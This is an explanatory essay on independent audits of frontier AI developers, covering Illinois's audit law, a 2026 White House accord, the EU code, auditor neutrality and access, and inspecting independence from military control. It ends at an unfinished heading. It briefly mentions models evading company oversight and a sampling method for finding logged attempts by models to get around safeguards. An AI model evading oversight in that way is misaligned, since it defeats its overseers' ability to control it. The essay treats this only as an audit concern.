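# Auditing AI Developers for Safety, Security and Independence from Military Control

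## What a governance audit is and which rules call for one

A governance audit is an outside check of how a company makes decisions and whether it carries them out. Inspectors compare the company's rules, incentives and internal controls with stated criteria and issue a written conclusion. They may come from a private firm, a nonprofit, a public body or a treaty organisation. Financial auditors have done similar work on company accounts for well over a century, but it is new for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The first American state law requiring them to hire an independent auditor dates from July 2026, and the requirement takes effect in 2028.

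Inspectors at an AI developer might examine its safety process (how it tests models for severe risks and how it responds to bad results), its security (whether an outsider or a disloyal employee could steal a model or tamper with it) and its independence from the military (whether armed forces or defence ministries direct it). Governments have begun to write rules for audits of safety and security. There appears to be no established audit of independence from the military, so an inspector has to assemble a method from legal tests of corporate control, the practice of arms-control inspectors and a handful of recent disputes.

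### The parts of an audit

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a systematic, independent process of gathering evidence about what an entity is or does, evaluating that evidence, and reporting the result to the people with a stake in it.

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place. The promise is the claim, and it supplies the criteria, without which the examiner could only give an opinion about the company. The evidence might be dated test results, the minutes of the meeting that approved the release, and interviews with the people who attended. The examiner has to be someone who neither ran the tests nor sat in that meeting, because otherwise the company would be assessing itself. The examiner might conclude that the company kept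 its promise for the spring model but broke it for the autumn one, because managers approved the release four days before the test results arrived.

People often use "audit" for neighbouring activities, and the differences matter for what a reader can conclude from a pass.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In the weapons case, testers would ask the model laboratory questions and have biologists score the answers. An inspector can use the score as evidence, but it doesn't show how well the company is run. A firm with very poor internal controls will pass if its model is too weak to be dangerous, and a model may fail badly even though the well-run firm that built it then responds exactly as it promised.

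In certification, a certification body examines an organisation's management system and, if satisfied, certifies that it meets a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. This usually involves an audit, but customers mostly learn that the company passed, not what the examiners found or where it fell short.

In a government inspection, the state itself examines the developer, for its own purposes. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 in which President Trump told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for government access to AI models for up to thirty days before release. Government specialists may well find things that a private auditor would miss. But the National Security Agency is part of the US Defense Department, so it would be an interested party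 in judging whether the military controls a developer.

### Three layers of audit

Mökander and colleagues wrote their paper because older methods of auditing AI did not suit large language models. Researchers knew how to audit a single application, such as a recruitment tool, against the requirements of its sector. But one company trains a large language model, and many others then adapt it to uses the first company never considered. The model's risks are hard to judge without knowing how it will be used, and it is hard to say who is responsible when something goes wrong downstream.

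Mökander and colleagues proposed auditing at three levels. A governance audit examines the company that designs and distributes the model. A model audit examines the model itself, after pre-training (the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns general patterns from a huge body of text) and before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model. They argue that the three levels give meaningful assurance only if auditors coordinate them, using the results of one audit in the next. For instance, if a governance audit finds that a developer tested its safeguards only in English, the model auditors can start by testing them in other languages.

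They give the governance audit three tasks:

- Review whether the company's governance structures are adequate, including whether its quality management can catch the risks peculiar to language models.
- Create an audit trail of how the model came about: its intended purpose, the design choices, the training and the testing, in chronological order.
- Map roles and responsibilities inside the company, so that when a system fails somebody can say whose failure it was.

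The last of these is probably the most useful for everything that follows, though it sounds bureaucratic. An inspector can't say much about the safety process without knowing who had the power to stop a release, and any inquiry into outside control would also have to begin with who makes the decisions.

Mökander and colleagues deliberately did not address who should conduct the audits or how to ensure that the audits lead to action, and much of the current argument is about those questions. They also acknowledged that empirical research had not yet shown whether the mechanisms then available for governing language models were effective or even feasible. Their scheme places the model audit just before release, which is late if the company has already been using the model internally for months ("internal deployment"). Illinois legislators, writing three years after the scheme was published,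 explicitly covered internal use.

### The Illinois Act

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, call it the first state law to require independent third-party audits of frontier developers. California and New York already had transparency and reporting duties, but did not require audits. The briefing also notes that the bill became law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. It met little opposition in the legislature, passing the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

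The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a "large frontier developer" to retain an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up that trains such a model before it has customers is therefore exempt from the audit, but it must still publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents.

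What the auditor checks is compliance with Section 10 of the Act. The core of that section is a safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks a developer tests for and what it does about them (the statutory term is "frontier AI framework"). The developer must write one, publish it, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework has to describe, among other things:

- the thresholds at which the developer considers a model capable of posing a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it then applies;
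- how it reviews those assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
- how it manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets around the company's oversight;
- the internal governance that is supposed to make all this happen.

Legislators chose the topics and left the content to the companies, so the auditor will mostly judge a developer against its own promises. This is a real check, since plenty of companies fail to follow their own policies, but it gives them a reason to be vague, because a commitment to "appropriate mitigations" is much easier to meet than a specific number. The main counterweight is that the framework is public. It is on the company's website, and a developer that materially changes it has 30 days to publish the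 new version with a justification.

Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations, but the statute requires the auditor to assess only "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours falls outside that section, as do the ownership filings and the staff-reporting channels. An auditor would examine whether the company has a process for responding to incidents and follows it, but has no statutory duty to check whether the company reported them to the state on time.

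Under the rules set by the Illinois General Assembly, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. No state panel assigns auditors, so the developer chooses and pays its own, but it may not make the payment or its size depend on the audit's result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

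The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. The developer may impose security protocols, which can mean reading documents on the premises, limits on taking notes and a ban on carrying copies away. These limits are sensible because a developer's security plans would be worth stealing from an auditor's laptop, but they could also make the work very slow. The access clause covers "materials" and doesn't expressly provide for interviewing staff or running the models, so whether an auditor can do either may depend on what it negotiates.

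The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and assess the internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have any real power. It must also list the personnel involved, disclose conflicts of interest, explain the methodology and the information reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it describes the nature of each redaction and the reason for it. The same redactions may apply when the state officials ask for the report itself, so only the developer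 has a guaranteed right to the full text.

The penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies that must be audited. Only the attorney general can sue, and may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and failing to comply with one's own framework. An unfavorable audit report is not itself a violation, though it could help the attorney general bring a case. For the smallest company subject to the audit duty, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum first penalty is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The embarrassment of having a deviation published might well deter a company more than the penalty.

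### The White House Accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six technology companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the document at length. The accord's four "layers of controls and audits" are as follows.

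The company's own controls form the lowest layer. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure they do not break into technical systems. Above that, an internal team, much like an internal audit department, checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes those that don't. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". At the top, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all the layers below and oversees the fixes.

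This four-layer design is quite orthodox and would be familiar to anyone who has worked in a bank, but the signatories left problematic gaps in it. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method; the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. None of the four layers provides for publication. The external auditor's report would naturally go to the board committee, and the public would hear about it only if the company chose to tell them.

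The deadlines were set later, in a White House statement issued after members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December 2026, according to a wire report carried by CNA (2026). SpaceX attended the meeting, although the original signatory was xAI; both are Elon Musk's companies. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

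Oddly, the auditor is due a month before the standards are, so for at least a few weeks some auditors may hold contracts to assess controls against criteria that don't exist yet. Perhaps the auditors will help write the criteria, but then they would be examining work they helped produce. The auditor's role has also changed. In September, the external auditor was to assess whether the controls work, which is a governance audit. In the December statement, as CNA reports it, the auditor is there "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like testing models. A company could hire excellent model testers, meet the December milestone as worded, and still have nobody from outside examining how it makes decisions.

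All of this is voluntary, including the dates. Trump and the companies wrote in the Accord that it may make sense over time to turn these steps into law, but as of December 2026 a signatory that misses a milestone violates no statute. The Accord is also unlikely to displace the Illinois audit. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if that document sets standards for incident reporting and requires independent audits at least about as strict as the state's own. The four layers contain no incident-reporting standard.

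### California's bills and the European code

The 2025 versions of two California bills focus on auditors. Assembly Bill 1405 would require people who audit AI systems to enrol with the state, and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Senate Bill 813 would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers who obtained a certificate would gain some protection in injury lawsuits. Neither version would require a frontier developer to undergo an audit. This is consistent with Levi and colleagues, who in July 2026 counted Illinois as the first state to require one.

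The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, signatories commit to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model in addition to testing it themselves. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no one qualified. The results go to the Commission's AI Office, and the public sees a summary at most.

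In Mökander and colleagues' terms, that is a model audit. The commitment has outsiders evaluate the model, but the company itself largely checks whether it followed its own safety framework, with oversight from the AI Office. Illinois requires an outsider to examine the company, but for model assessments it requires only that the framework describe how the developer uses third parties. A developer subject to both would get something close to a governance audit and a model audit, two of the three layers. None of these rules calls for the third, an application audit.

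| Rule | What is audited | By whom | Who sees the report | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act (audits from 2028) | Compliance with Section 10, including the developer's own safety framework | Independent third party that the developer picks and pays | Company in full; public and state officials with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| White House Accord (2026) | Whether internal controls, monitoring and detection work | External auditor or evaluator that the company picks | Board committee; no duty to publish | No legal penalty |
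| EU code of practice (2025) | Models with systemic risk | Qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions | AI Office; at most a summary for the public | No penalty for leaving the code; breaches of the AI Act itself can cost up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | AI models put forward for certification | Private bodies that the attorney general designates | Mainly the certifying body and the state | Loss of the certificate and its legal protection |
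| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | No audit duty; a register of AI auditors | Enrolled auditors | No duty to publish audit reports | No penalty for going without an audit |

### Whether any of them tests independence from the military

None of these rules requires an auditor to ask whether a defence ministry can decide what the company builds, releases, refuses or discloses.

In Illinois the gap is partly deliberate. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Illinois General Assembly included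 exceptions, one of which covers risk from "lawful activity of the federal government".

That exception removes one kind of risk from the definition, but the company is still subject to the Act. A developer with a Pentagon contract still needs a framework and an auditor, and has to guard its model weights. The exception also covers only lawful federal activity, so it doesn't apply to a foreign army's use of a model. However, because the framework only has to deal with catastrophic risk as defined, a developer can leave out dangers from the American armed forces lawfully using its models, and an auditor who finds the subject missing has no deviation to report. If an auditor did come across something relevant during other work, the developer could redact it from the published version where national security required.

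The Accord's controls cover what models do. None of them covers who gives the company its instructions, and it would be surprising if any did, since the other signatory is the commander-in-chief of the US armed forces. The European code is based on the EU's AI Act, which excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The closest thing to a relevant duty is in a part of the Illinois Act that the auditor doesn't have to check. From January 2027 a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state. If the developer is privately held, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or did so in the preceding five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50 percent. The filing would show that a defence ministry had bought a large stake in a private developer, but not that it had influence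 through a contract, a security clearance or a telephone call.

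## Choosing inspectors who are neutral

An inspector is neutral if the company, its rivals and the governments with a stake in the result have no leverage over what the inspector reports. Illinois and the White House Accord both let the developer choose its own auditor, which gives the developer leverage from the start. Leverage usually comes from ordinary business, which is probably a bigger worry than outright bribery. It depends on who hired the inspectors, who pays them, who can dismiss them, what else they own or sell, and whether they know enough to disagree with the people they are inspecting.

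### Who selects and who pays

Suppose a developer asks three honest audit firms to bid for its annual audit. One always asks for the minutes of meetings that nobody mentioned, while another finishes on time and rarely finds anything serious. If the developer hires the latter, it has made a favorable finding more likely before the audit begins, even though nobody has lied. The losing firms will also notice that rarely finding serious problems helps a firm win contracts.

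Payment can later bias the finding. A firm that earns much of its income from one client will hesitate to report that the client broke its own safety policy. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares the problem to credit ratings, where bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. That arrangement undermined public trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis.

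The obvious safeguard is to take both decisions away from the company. There is good experimental evidence that this can work, although it comes from factories in India rather than AI developers.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. The state's pollution regulator doubted the auditors' results and worked with the researchers on a different system. The sample was 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre behind the study. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

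The new system assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a common pool instead of having the plant pay them, and gave them a bonus for accurate reports. It also sent other technicians to measure the same pollutants again, with the same equipment and procedures, so the researchers could see how accurate an auditor's figures were.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, they were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Better auditing also led the plants to cut their emissions. Duflo and colleagues put the fall at 0.21 standard deviations, a measure based on how widely emissions vary between plants, while J-PAL puts it at 28 percent and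 adds that the highest-polluting plants accounted for most of it.

Gujarat extended the reform across the state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, so neither they nor the regulator's officials have any say in who inspects which plant. The plants pay a fixed price.

An AI version might have every large developer pay a set fee into a pool, from which a public agency would pay auditors that it drew by lot from an approved list. But there are reasons to expect less from it than Gujarat got:

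- The experiment tested a package, so it can't tell us how much of the gain came from the random draw and how much from the pooled fees, the repeat measurements or the bonus.
- Pollution is a quantity that somebody else can measure again. Whether a safety team really had the power to stop a release is a judgment, and two careful teams could honestly disagree about it, which makes it hard to pay a bonus for accuracy.
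- Gujarat had hundreds of plants, while only six companies signed the Accord. If four audit firms can do the work, each will meet the same developers again and again, and will know it.

Repeat checks could still help with the factual parts of an audit. For example, a second team could pick ten release decisions at random and check whether the test results arrived before each approval, as the auditor reported.

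Industry funding also comes up in plans for a national body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. As a safeguard, public members of FINRA's board must outnumber industry members. Nguyen and colleagues report a lingering concern that the public members' interests shift over time, and that the board's priorities shift with them. They would instead divide the money by purpose, so that only funds from outside the industry pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested", while companies could pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do the evaluating. Dividing the funding this way seems better than relying on the make-up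 of the board, because whoever writes the criteria can decide the result of many audits in advance.

### Who can dismiss them

A developer that can't choose its auditor may still be able to dismiss it. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a comparison of auditing in nine industries by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, points out that an auditor chosen by the company has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be chosen again. An auditor appointed by a public authority also wants to keep the job, but must impress the authority to do so.

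A company can also push an inspector out without dismissing them, by no longer answering questions or by insisting that an awkward subject was never part of the contract. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers should commit money and access for several years in a single agreement, so that they can't quietly withdraw the money or access later. Fixed terms, dismissal only for a stated cause, and public notice when an auditor leaves early would also be sensible safeguards. American listed companies already have to disclose a change of financial auditor and any recent disagreements with the departing one.

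A fixed, non-renewable term would remove inspectors' temptation to please the client. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, limits its inspectors to seven years. But *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, says the limit drives away people whom the organisation has spent years training.

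A minister who can remove the head of a public inspectorate at will has much the same influence over it as a client has over an audit firm. This matters most when the audit concerns another part of the same government.

### What they may own, sell and know

Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. This rule addresses the most obvious conflict but does not cover rivals or governments. An inspector gains from a bad report if they own shares in a competing developer, and from a good one if they hope for a job at the company. Nguyen and colleagues want conflict rules strong enough to make evaluation a career in itself rather than a step toward a job at a frontier developer.

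Consulting creates a subtler conflict, because a firm that helped design a company's safety controls would later be auditing its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says readers should doubt the auditor's objectivity in such cases, and asks assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start. Disclosure is useful because it makes the conflict visible, but it doesn't remove it, so when the conflict is large it is better for the auditor to refuse the job.

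An inspector may also be neutral on one question and have a conflict of interest on another. A cybersecurity firm that earns most of its money from defence ministries might be an excellent judge of whether a developer's model weights are safe from thieves, but it would be a bad choice for deciding whether a defence ministry controls the developer. So inspectors should declare their interests separately for safety, security and independence from the military.

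Expertise affects neutrality because inspectors who don't understand the evidence have to accept the company's explanation of it. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who know how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and internal controls. She argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. A machine-learning researcher may spot a badly designed test but fail to notice that a safety committee has never said no. To assess independence from military control, a team would probably also need a specialist in government contracts.

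Technical experts are expensive and mostly work for the industry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Anyone hired from a developer may still own its shares and have many friends there. The shortage affects governance audits less than model evaluations. Stein and colleagues judge that governance audits need skills close to those of existing compliance auditors, and that the rarest expertise is needed only for testing models against serious threats. A governance team might manage with a few engineers, provided they have sold their shares and stay away from their former employers.

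### Public bodies or private firms

Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes, mostly American, to see when governments do the audits themselves. These included the regimes for aircraft certification, nuclear plant cybersecurity, radio devices and the annual reports of listed companies. For each regime, they estimated how severe and uncertain the risks were, how hard companies' claims were to verify, how sensitive the information was, and how few companies dominated the market.

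Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these scores were high. In nuclear cybersecurity, officials collect the evidence together with the plant's staff and judge it themselves. Private parties do most of the auditing of radio devices, because the devices are too numerous and varied for any agency to test each one and the potential harm is fairly low.

The paper describes four idealised types of auditor. Real auditors often fall short of these ideals. Stein and colleagues note that many publicly appointed auditors currently have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also do consulting.

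| Type of auditor | What it has reason to do | Capacity and skills | Access to sensitive material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Satisfy public scrutiny | Slow to expand; builds expertise if the public cares about the risk | Clearances and a legal mandate |
| Outside auditor that a public authority appoints | Do good work, to win reappointment | Slow tendering; specialised experts | Depends on clearance |
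| Outside auditor that the company selects | Be lenient, to win reappointment | Flexible; specialised experts | Depends on clearance |
| The company's own staff | Serve the company's interests | Available at once; know the product | Internal access |

From this they derive a three-step procedure for policymakers. Policymakers first ask how critical the audit is, which determines how much independence it needs. They then ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access for the expected number of audits. Finally, they use the answers to choose a type of auditor. The proposal would let companies select their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the testing is standardised.

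For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in model evaluations that concern critical risks and need access to a model's inner workings. They would leave governance and security audits largely to private firms under public oversight, with schemes to accredit auditors and penalties for poor work. They favor private firms here because methods for these audits already exist in other industries and because most of the work, apart from some security audits, doesn't involve information that would harm the public if leaked. They estimate that even this divided system would need hundreds of full-time public employees in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union, though they call the figure a rough first approximation.

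Stein and colleagues describe what governments have done in nine industries, but they did not measure how well the regimes worked. They assumed, from earlier theory, that auditing works well when the type of auditor suits the conditions. Gujarat shows that normal practice can fail, because companies there normally hired their own auditors and the resulting reports were systematically false. The Gujarat reform kept the private auditors but changed their incentives, so who controls an inspector's appointment and pay may matter more than whether the inspector is a civil servant.

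The comparison also covers only civilian audits within a single country. Stein and colleagues treat sensitive information as a reason to use a public body with security clearances. A secret defence contract is very sensitive, so by the same reasoning a public body would check whether a developer is independent of military control. The natural candidate would belong to the government whose influence is in question.

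### Calls to license auditors

The Accord does not define who counts as an independent auditor, and within six weeks of its signing, people in the audit business were asking for rules. Desai's list includes minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the auditors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate". *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a working auditor, also asks for rules and argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

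Both arguments come from people with a commercial interest. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that provides accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. Rules that favour accredited firms would bring her company business and could shut out university groups and small nonprofits that are good at testing models but have never been accredited. Still, she describes a real gap, because without a minimum standard, two developers can both claim to have had an independent audit even if one paid for a much easier one. Stein and colleagues, who are academics, also recommend accreditation.

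These proposals are less strict than a true licence, which would make it illegal to do the work without permission. The closest equivalent in legislation is the enrolment scheme in the 2025 version of California's Assembly Bill 1405.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed auditing standards can do harm because they multiply, contradict each other and go out of date. Its example is ChatGPT, which in less than a year moved to a new underlying model and then began to handle and generate images. A standard that suited the original product would have missed much of what the later one could do. The paper proposes a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods, as comparable bodies do in accounting and nuclear power, and warns that industries have captured such regulators before.

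A licence could set a minimum standard for auditors while a board kept their methods current. But if audit firms funded or dominated the board, they could write rules that suited their existing services. Licensing also doesn't change who chooses and pays the auditor. A licensed auditor who wants to be rehired is still under pressure to please the client, though the threat of losing the licence gives the auditor a reason to resist.

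### Inspectors that rival states would accept

All these safeguards assume that readers trust the country where the audit takes place. A Chinese official has little reason to trust an American auditor, even one an American agency chose by lot, and an American official would have as little reason to trust a Chinese one. Arms-control negotiators have dealt with this problem for decades.

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms-control agreements. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used it to sort 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements, dating from 1959 to 2015, by who does the inspecting. The states may inspect each other, the treaty may set up its own body, or the parties may borrow an existing outside organisation. (Andersson Sundén and colleagues, working from the same 99 mechanisms, count 33 treaties.)

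In agreements between two states, 58 of 61 mechanisms had the states inspect each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither team was neutral, and the arrangement relied on each side having its own people at the other's gate.

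Agreements among several states are more varied. The states inspected each other in 53 percent of the mechanisms, a treaty's own body inspected them in 26 percent, and an outside body did in 21 percent. Institutions ran only 21 percent of all mechanisms in the data, but they ran 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which follow an accusation of cheating. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters when the parties are adversaries.

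That reading is reasonable, but both Uppsala analyses came out of a research sprint in April 2026, and thirteen cases are not many. The database also records what treaties allow, which can differ from what happens in practice. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have historically not invoked formal challenge inspections when a great power was protecting the suspected violator.

Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing developers under near-term bilateral agreements, then build towards an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges won't be enough and want a new body modelled on the OPCW, because its findings would be harder to dismiss as political. They would also have inspections start automatically when computing patterns are unusual, so that no state has to make an accusation. This could help find a secret training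 run, but it would do little to show whether the military controls a developer, because military orders can't be detected from a data centre's electricity use.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that assigns audits more precisely. It would apply to models above a threshold of training computation, which national AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) would set and revise. The work would then divide as follows:

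- Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the models during development, with access to their inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure that development paused.
- Accredited private bodies could audit the developers' security and governance, including whether they manage risk properly and have a culture that takes safety seriously.
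- An international institution might inspect sites to check that states were complying, which Scholefield and colleagues think could reduce suspicion between them.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and they think it would need both the United States and China to be effective. The proposal is close to Stein and colleagues' division of labour, applied internationally. It does not specify who would select and pay the private bodies.

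Clearance is a problem here too. Scholefield and colleagues accept that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, and conclude that institutes would need to recognise each other's results. This is plausible for the United States and Britain, whose institutes have already tested models together. The United States and China, however, would each have to trust the other government's results on the models that worried them most. The governance audits would also not establish whether a developer is independent of military control, because the proposed criteria concern how it manages risk, not who gives it orders.

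### When the evidence is a secret contract

Suppose an American developer has a classified contract with the US Defense Department, and inspectors want to know whether it lets the department delay a release or forbid a disclosure. US officials are not neutral, because the department suspected of control is part of their government. But that government also decides who may read the contract, so in effect one of the parties under examination chooses who sees the most important document. No arrangement removes this problem entirely, but some handle it better than others.

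A mixed team would combine one or two people with clearance and several inspectors from elsewhere, perhaps including other countries. Those with clearance would read the contract, and everybody would examine the unclassified evidence, such as ownership records and most board minutes. This arrangement needs the least new law of the three. But for the contract itself, the team would depend on a few people approved by a government with a stake in the outcome, and their colleagues couldn't check what they reported. Nguyen and colleagues suggest something similar for evaluating models, pairing an institution such as RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Long experience of national-security work would help an inspector examine the military question, but it may also create a conflict of interest.

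Inspectors from a third country may well be more neutral on unclassified matters, but they would need clearance to see classified ones. The United States would probably show a secret contract to citizens of a close ally sooner than to citizens of a non-aligned state, but China would trust the ally's citizens least. An inspector from a country that both sides trusted might therefore never see the contract.

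A treaty secretariat would have its own staff, drawn from many states, and a rival state would probably trust its findings more than any other inspector's. Its main advantage is that governments would agree on access in advance. The home government could still refuse to hand over a contract, but it would openly be breaking a promise to other states instead of turning down a request. But no such body exists for AI. To create one, governments would have to open defence contracts to an organisation that employs their rivals' citizens, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to agree to that soon.

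For the next few years, the mixed team is probably the only workable choice, and its organisers should try to limit the home government's influence. They could look for cleared members who have never worked for the defence ministry or its contractors, and who answer to a legislature or a court. The whole team should agree beforehand on the questions those members will use the contract to answer and on how much of each answer they may share. Nguyen and colleagues recommend settling levels of disclosure from the first day, because officials tend to treat more information as secret when nobody has defined what counts. The report should also identify every conclusion based solely on documents that only the cleared members read. If the government refuses to clear anyone the others can accept, the inspectors should say that they could not reach a conclusion about the contract, and should not pass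 the company based on the documents they did see.

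## Agreeing on access and the right to publish

The conclusions neutral inspectors can draw depend on what they get to examine. Suppose a developer claims that its models never tried to get around its safeguards while employees were using them. If inspectors draw 300 transcripts at random from the company's logs and find no such attempt, they can be about 95 percent confident that attempts occur in fewer than 1 transcript in 100. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would have to examine about 30,000 transcripts and find no attempts. But if the company picks the transcripts, the inspectors learn nothing reliable about the others, no matter how many they read.

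Inspectors also need the right to publish, because a finding that only the company sees can't help anyone else decide whether to trust the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cited confidentiality as a reason not to regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements.

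Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, inspectors at an American developer mostly depend on what they can negotiate.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about one particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's statements and examine its systems, processes and risks as a whole.

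| Level | What it offers | What Brundage and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best that outside assessors were achieving in January 2026 | A baseline for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible; leading companies should help run early pilots |
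| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; pilots should follow those for AAL-3 |

At a low level of assurance, auditors might accept, for example, the company's word that the model they are testing is the one employees use. To rule out deception, they would have to verify this themselves, perhaps by tracing which model runs on which machines, and nobody can yet do this kind of check reliably across a whole company. So no audit today, however good its access, can guarantee that a determined company didn't fool the auditors.

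Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access not only to the model but also to the training process, information on how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and staff for interviews. The amount of access would depend on what the audit covers and how much assurance it is meant to give. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, on the premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. That could be useful, but the auditors would then have to trust the summariser, which is harder if the company built it.

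The paper's many contributors include staff from METR and two other evaluators, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would benefit if developers had to give outsiders more access, though they also know better than most people what developers refuse to show.

### Anthropic's three tiers

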